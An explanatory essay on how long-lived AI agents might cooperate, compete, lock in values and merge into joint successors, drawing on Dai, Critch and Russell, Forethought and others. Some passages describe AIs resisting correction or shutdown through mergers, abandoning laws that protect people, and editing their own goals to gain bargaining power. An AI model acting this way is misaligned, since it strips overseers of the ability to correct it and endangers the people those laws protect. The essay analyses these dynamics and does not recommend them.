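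Partners could rely most on a promise to cooperate if it were part of the agent's permanent constitution and they could verify the signature. If it were part of the mission, the owner could approve its removal after an inspection. If it were a goal the agent had chosen for itself, it would have to be reversible, so it would be useless as a lasting commitment.

### Selection without death

Agents that never die can still hold a shrinking share of resources if other agents grow faster. Suppose two types start with equal resources, and one grows by 9% per period while the other grows by 10%. After about 76 periods, the slower type has grown roughly 700-fold, but its share of their combined resources has fallen from one half to one third. After 760 periods, its share is about 0.1%.

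A cooperator could fall behind this way if it gave 1% of its resources each period to people who can't repay it. It might still do a lot of good, because its total resources keep growing. But if both types bid for the same computers, the richer one can price the other out, as in Shulman's argument about emulations.

Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman have argued that caring about others needn't slow an agent's growth. As Tomasik (2013) explains in *The Future of Darwinism*, far-sighted agents with very different values all have reason to build up resources first and spend them on their goals later. At 10% growth per period, 1 point saved today becomes about 1,400 points after 76 periods. An altruist that waited would keep pace with a selfish rival and could eventually give far more than it could today.

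Waiting is risky if the altruist might lose its values or resources before it gives anything away. In this example, waiting increases the expected gift only if the chance of losing everything is below about 9% per period. Waiting also does nothing for people who need help now.

A patient altruist might even exploit its partners. Defecting on a cooperator gives it 1 extra point to invest but leaves the partner 3 points worse off. If both would have invested their points at 10%, defecting reduces their combined future wealth, so an altruist that cared about the total would refuse. But it might defect to increase the total if it thought the partner would waste the points. An agent that values treating each partner well is safer to deal with than one that cares only about the eventual total.

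Christiano adds that selection favours patience. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, for example, so people who care about the distant future may gain more influence over it. Tomasik doubts that this gives altruists much advantage, because selfish agents that expect to live for billions of years would be just as patient. He thinks altruism might survive as a minority value alongside strategic corporations, governments and egoists.

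### How long lives affect cooperation

Long lives make it easier to meet the repeated-game condition that partners have at least a one-third chance of meeting again. They also help cooperation survive larger temptations. In the earlier four-round relationships, a one-time gain of more than 8 points was enough to end cooperation, but if two agents expect a thousand more rounds, the gain has to exceed 2,000. Long lives help only if the agents care about those later rounds. An agent that wants only to finish today's task has a short horizon even if its software could run for centuries.

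Records of past behaviour are also more valuable to agents that last, because what an agent gives up as a newcomer to earn trust is spread over a thousand meetings instead of ten. The drift towards unconditional cooperation should slow when fewer new agents replace old ones, unless existing agents edit out their own checks on whether partners cooperate.

But long lives also help whoever gets ahead early stay ahead. If exploiters seize half of all resources before others learn to recognise them, and everyone's wealth then grows by 10% per period, the exploiters keep half indefinitely. Refusing to deal with them prevents new exploitation but doesn't take away what they already have. If their wealth stopped growing, the ratio of their wealth to the cooperators' would halve about every seven periods, but they might still have enough to keep running for a very long time.

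Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes death as a natural limit on how long values and power stay entrenched. In its example, if Stalin had been able to live on as a digital mind and fill the government, police and army with copies of himself, his regime could have lasted indefinitely unless outsiders interfered. The same mechanism could preserve a generous regime, so immortality protects whichever values its first powerful users have.

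Bad norms might also last longer. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science often progresses because older generations die and newer ones hold better views, and Forethought suggests that morality might too. A population of AI agents that had settled on shunning, which gives a bad record to anyone who deals with a bad agent, might need to persuade its existing members to adopt a better norm because no new generation would replace them.

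### Permanent values or permanent competition

These advantages for early winners could become permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, whose work Forethought draws on, describe global value lock-in as a point after which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than before and are very unlikely to adopt values outside that range. Competition might then still affect who gets rich, but it would have little effect on which values survive.

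Forethought describes how a dominant power could bring this about. The power would write a constitution, train an advanced AI system to enforce it, give that system control of the police and military, and store copies of the system in many places. The rulers could reload the original to check whether the working versions were still loyal as they learned and changed. Two countries could use similar systems to enforce a treaty.

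The rulers wouldn't need all this technology at once. If they could secure their power for 10 years, they might use that time to secure it for another 20, and then for 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Forethought also thinks that several powers could preserve their values without a world government if defence were much easier than attack. Cooperators could then keep out an exploitative neighbour, but they couldn't remove it.

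Forethought isn't certain that any of this will happen. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson replied to an earlier version of the lock-in argument. He doubts that one AI system will suddenly leap ahead of all the others. Even if one power ruled Earth for a very long time, he expects it would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

Competition might also continue among the AI agents themselves. Christiano and Shulman's argument for patience assumes that an agent can preserve its values as it grows without falling behind. But an agent has to redesign itself or build successors to keep up, and checking that each new version shares its values takes time and resources. An agent that doesn't care whether its successors share its values can skip these checks.

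If checking reduced growth from 10% to 9% per period, the size of careful agents relative to reckless ones would halve every 76 periods. The reckless agents' successors would have more varied values, and competition would select among them. But an agent that doesn't preserve its values at all leaves few successors that share them, so selection might favour agents that preserve their values fairly well but not perfectly.

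This would make it hard for an intrinsic cooperator to put off helping others until it had won, because by then its successors might no longer want to help. Their concern for others would be more likely to last if it also helped them attract partners or resources along the way.

The checks may be a net benefit when partners can see them. An agent with proven, stable values can make lasting commitments and earn 2 points in deals where a reckless agent would earn 0. Careful agents should therefore do better where growth depends on trust, and reckless ones where anyone can seize new resources without a partner.

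## Mergers between agents

Even careful agents with stable values have to keep proving to their partners that those values haven't changed. Two agents could avoid this by merging, which means replacing themselves with one agent that pursues a combination of their goals.

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that do. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have to supervise managers and staff who have their own aims. Dai argued that AIs could avoid both sets of problems by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their goals, then giving it all their information and assets. The new AI would have exactly the goals they had agreed on, so nobody would need to supervise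 it.

The original AIs would have to check their successor only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. The original AIs could build the successor where both could watch, gradually transfer their resources to it and then shut down. An agent that changed its goals back after the transfer would gain nothing, because it would no longer control anything.

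In the donation game, the successor decides for both sides. It makes each side help the other, so each gains 2 points, even in the last round or in a deal that nobody can audit.

Agents that can't merge but can edit themselves could all adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party to check the edits. Dai noted that this process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

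### What merging would do to law

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* draws two conclusions from Dai's idea, one of which concerns Robin Hanson's hope that people could live safely alongside far more capable robots if both lived under the same laws. The robots would need property law to keep the peace among themselves, and it would protect people's savings too. But AIs that can merge don't need laws among themselves, so they would have less reason to preserve any that protect people. Merging would also undermine the suggestion that AI agents might punish each other for mistreating people, since punishment requires separate agents.

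An AI that can't merge with others may lose to AIs that can. If people can shut down or correct an AI and all its successors, another AI would be unlikely to agree to a joint successor that the first AI's owner could switch off. Competition might therefore favour AIs that people can't correct.

### Adding up goals when beliefs differ

Dai's weighted average has a formal basis in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. If two parties agree on how likely every outcome is, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises

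*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂,

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ measure how well an outcome satisfies each party, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ never change.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) proved that fixed weights aren't enough when the parties have different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

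No fixed weights can produce this bet. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always halves the cake. If it is higher, Alice always gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. Critch and Russell's rule multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to what the robot has since observed. If the weights start out equal and the cake turns out to be red, they become 90% for Alice and 10% for Bob, so Alice gets the whole cake. The robot must also use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that party. Critch (2017) derived an earlier version of this rule in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

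A merger on these terms gives more influence to whichever agent predicts better. Suppose two agents start with equal weights, and one gives a probability of 60% to each event that happens, while the other gives 50%. After 20 observations, the weaker predictor's weight falls to about 2.5%. A cooperator that overestimates how honest strangers are could lose its influence this way, even if the merger weighted its values fairly at the start.

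Simpler ways of combining goals and beliefs can prevent a merger. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagined two AIs that find a safe with a combination lock. Each is 90% sure of the combination, but they have different guesses. A guess costs $1, which is worth 2 units to either AI, and the safe's contents are worth 3. Separately, each AI would try its guess, because the expected gain of 2.7 units is more than the 2 it would give up. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, for an expected gain of only 1.35 units, so it would try neither. The two AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

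In Dai's other example, one AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, the other wants at least 60% turned into staples, and both consider anything less worthless. A successor that maximises the sum of the two goals would pursue whichever is even slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss, but an agent that maximises expected value never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes. If the AIs weighted the goals so that they tied, the successor would be indifferent between the coin toss and either goal, so the AIs would have to build the toss into its instructions.

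### How goodwill loses weight

Suppose one agent values both parties' points equally and the other values only its own. If *a* and *b* are the two parties' points, the first agent's goal is ½*a* + ½*b* and the second's is *b*. A successor that gives the two goals equal weight maximises

½(½*a* + ½*b*) + ½*b* = ¼*a* + ¾*b*.

The generous agent's interests get a quarter of the weight and the selfish agent's get three quarters, because the generous agent values its partner's interests as well as its own.

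This successor would make the generous side give up 1 point whenever the selfish side gained more than a third of a point. In the donation game, it would be indifferent about whether the selfish side returned the help, since the selfish side's loss of 1 point at a weight of ¾ equals the generous side's gain of 3 points at a weight of ¼. If help gave 2.9 points instead of 3, the selfish side would never help.

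The table shows what happens with other pairs of goals. The spiteful agent values its own points at 1.5 and its partner's at −0.5.

| First agent | Second agent | Weight on first agent's interests | Weight on second agent's interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 50% | 50% |
| Values both equally | Values both equally | 50% | 50% |
| Values both equally | Selfish | 25% | 75% |
| Selfish | Spiteful | 25% | 75% |
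| Values both equally | Spiteful | 0% | 100% |

These figures depend on the scale used for each agent's goal, because utilities have no natural unit. Here each agent's two weights add up to 1. If the generous agent's goal were *a* + *b* instead, its interests would get a third of the total weight, which is still less than its partner's would get.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard illustrated the same problem with a cake. Iago wants all of it, while Desdemona thinks an even split would be fair. A compromise halfway between their wishes gives Iago three quarters. *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* (Sobel 1998) shows that Desdemona's share could keep shrinking. If she accepts the compromise as the moral outcome, she wants only a quarter for herself. A new compromise between that wish and Iago's gives her an eighth, the next gives her a sixteenth, and so on until she has almost nothing.

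Bargaining over the division doesn't necessarily help the more altruistic party. In *Family Bargaining with Altruism*, Pollak (2022) analysed spouses who divide a fixed amount. If the wife prefers an even split and the husband wants everything, both would rather split evenly than give her more than half. The efficient bargains therefore range from half for her down to nothing, and the midpoint gives her a quarter. If both spouses care about each other, the range usually shrinks from both ends, which leaves them less to bargain over.

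Known spite has the opposite effect, according to Bolle and Otto's *Role-dependent Social Preferences*. They use Nash bargaining, a standard model in which the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Two selfish agents split a dollar equally. An agent that counts each cent its partner gets as a loss of half a cent would refuse less than a third of the dollar, and it gets 67 cents from a selfish partner. An agent that counts each of its partner's cents as a gain of a fifth of a cent gets only 37.5 cents from the same partner.

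### Remedies and the temptation to lie

One remedy is to count only what each agent wants for itself. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, excludes people's preferences about matters outside their own lives when he adds up utilities for society. In the example, the successor would then maximise ½*a* + ½*b*. This is also what the generous agent wanted, but the rule doesn't favour that agent, since it counts each side's interests equally.

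The remedy works badly for agents that want little for themselves. Sobel gives the example of somebody who would rather save 10,000 acres of rainforest than boost their career. An AI agent whose only goal was to save rainforests might have no self-regarding interests to count, and its goal would disappear in the merger.

Sobel proposes that each party decide which of its preferences should count, knowing how the procedure will combine them. For example, Desdemona would happily eat the whole cake if her leftovers would otherwise go to waste. Once she understood that the procedure would ensure fairness, she could submit her preference for the whole cake, and the procedure would give her half. An agent devoted to rainforests could use all its influence in the procedure to support them.

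Sobel acknowledges that this gives agents a reason to lie about their preferences. Desdemona's new answer is honest, but a selfish agent could claim to be spiteful and raise its weight from 50% to 75% in a merger with another selfish agent. The other agent could make the same claim, which would restore equal weights until one of them exaggerated further.

If agents can inspect each other's goals, they can't lie about them so easily, but they may have a reason to change them. A selfish agent that expected to merge could rewrite itself to be truly spiteful, because the larger share it would get from the merger would justify the change by its present goals. The prospect of merging could make agents less cooperative even before they merged. They could reduce this incentive by basing the merger on the goals each had before anyone suggested it, if reliable records of those goals existed.

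Threats can also change the terms. Suppose two selfish agents have 4 points to divide and get nothing without a deal, so they take 2 each. If one can credibly threaten to destroy 1 of the other's points unless they agree, Nash bargaining gives it 2.5 points and the other 1.5. Generous agents may be poor at making such threats. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) argues that altruists have difficulty enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish betrayal. An altruist might also find it hard to walk away from an unfair merger if its partner needed the deal.

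### Who would merge, and who would win

Strategic agents gain the most from merging when they have no other way to trust each other. In a one-off exchange without contracts, two strategic agents get 0 each, but they would get 2 each if they merged. Two intrinsic cooperators that recognise each other 90% of the time already average 1.8 each, so merging would add only 0.2.

Intrinsic cooperators should find it easier to agree on the terms of a merger. If both agents value everyone's points equally, they already have the same goal, so it doesn't matter how the merged agent weights their original goals. Oesterheld argues that separate agents can capture the full gains from trade if they all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their goals. These cooperators could do that without merging, although they would still need to exchange information and divide up the work.

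Some agents would refuse to merge, for reasons unrelated to payoff. An agent that values its own survival wouldn't want to shut down, and one that values being a good partner would lose its partner. But an agent that wants more profit for its user, or more paperclips, can pass that goal to a successor without losing anything it cares about.

A merger between selfish agents creates cooperation inside the new agent but no concern for anyone outside it. Like a group of loyal copies, the successor has good reason to exploit outsiders whenever that is safe. But if one of the original agents cared about outsiders, the successor would keep some of that concern. If ten agents merge with equal weights, and one of them gave a tenth of its weight to people who can't repay it, those people have 1% of the successor's weight. That could give them about 1% of its resources if each party values extra resources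 less the more it already has. Otherwise, the successor might give them nothing.

A merger only dilutes the caring agent's concern for others, whereas selection could have eliminated the agent. Merging may therefore be better than continued competition for preserving kinds of generosity that use a lot of resources, provided the generous agent joins while it still has enough resources to bargain for some weight in the merged agent's values.

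Whether merged agents would outcompete separate ones depends on how much separate agents lose through distrust and poor coordination. If merging saves agents the effort of checking each other's records and nothing else changes, merged agents should gradually take over. Present systems offer some evidence that one agent can coordinate better than several. In the shared-budget test by Paliskara and colleagues, for example, a single agent did about twice as well as a team.

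Size also has drawbacks. Empires have often stopped growing because generals and officials served themselves instead of the ruler. A merged AI might avoid this by sending out copies of itself. But if it spread across a solar system, messages between its parts would take minutes or hours, so each part would have to make many decisions alone.

### Selection inside a merged agent

Merging reduces the number of competitors quickly. If 1,024 agents merged in pairs, and the merged agents kept merging in pairs, a single agent would remain after ten rounds. It would have no rivals, so competition between whole agents would no longer determine which type spreads. Its values would depend on which agents existed when merging began and how well they bargained.

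Selection could resume among the processes inside a merged agent. Biologists study this problem in evolutionary transitions in individuality, in which separate organisms become parts of a new one. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) distinguishes fraternal transitions, which join relatives, from egalitarian ones, which join unrelated partners. Cells that stayed together to form the first animals made a fraternal transition, while two different microbes made an egalitarian one when they merged into the ancestor of complex cells. A merger between different AI agents would be egalitarian, so its designers would have to keep one partner's processes from multiplying at the other's expense.

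*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* describes an experiment in which researchers put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into 60 small wells. The two kinds differed only in a fluorescent protein, but the green ones grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers used the communities in 30 of the wells to start two new ones each, and discarded the rest. When they chose the 30 at random, only green bacteria remained after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an even mix, both colours survived.

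Competition between communities kept the partnership balanced. An AI that had merged with all its rivals would have no such competition to restrain its parts. Animals face a similar threat from cancer, in which cells keep dividing despite the body's signals to stop. Natural selection has favoured defences against cancer because animals without them leave fewer offspring. The merged AI would have no offspring or rivals to replace it if its defences failed, so it would have to design adequate ones in advance.

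Suppose one of a merged agent's million internal processes starts claiming extra computing power and so multiplies at a rate 0.1 higher than the others. Its descendants would make up half the total after about 138 units of time. Controlling copying centrally or regularly comparing processes with a saved original could prevent this. A process might also escape and start a new population of competitors. This would resemble the cancers Rainey describes in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, which spread from one animal to another and have become independent lineages.

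Agents might also merge temporarily, like the cells of some slime moulds, which live separately, join together to reproduce and then disperse. Agents could form a joint agent for one project and divide the proceeds afterwards. They would have to agree in advance how to separate, and any process that would later belong to one side would have a reason to favour that side as the separation approached.

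### Why present models cannot merge this way

*why should we expect ais to coordinate well* objects that AIs increasingly seem unlikely to have explicit utility functions. If so, proposing that they merge their utility functions is hardly more realistic than telling people to do the same. Nobody can find a formula for a language model's goals in its weights and add it to another model's formula.

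Supporters of the idea reply that the agents wouldn't need a formula. The agents might instead find the parts of each network that evaluate outcomes, then train a successor to score well on a weighted average of the two evaluations. This assumes those parts can be separated from the rest of the network. Agents with separable goals might have an advantage because they could merge, but only if they are otherwise nearly as capable as other agents.

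Verifying the successor may also be harder than Dai expected. He assumed the parties could confirm what it would optimise while they built it, but they can watch every step of a neural network's training and still not know what goals result. The same post compares reading another AI's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans, and argues that interpretability would have to improve greatly first. A mistake would be more serious than in ordinary trade, because an agent that loses 1 point to a cheat can refuse the next deal, while one that has given all its assets to a flawed successor can't get them back.

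Developers can already merge two models by averaging their weights, but this is different from averaging their goals. Two networks can do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their weights can produce a network that can't do that calculation. Averaging works better for models trained from the same starting point. Even then, if one model values both parties equally and the other is selfish, the merged model may not value the parties at ¼ and ¾.

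The closest present equivalent to a merger is one agent that serves several users. Critch and Russell had such arrangements in mind, including an office assistant for a whole team and a security system shared by several countries. They hoped that fair rules for sharing an AI would make countries less inclined to race to build their own. Unlike agents that merge and shut down, the users of a shared agent could still complain, renegotiate or leave.
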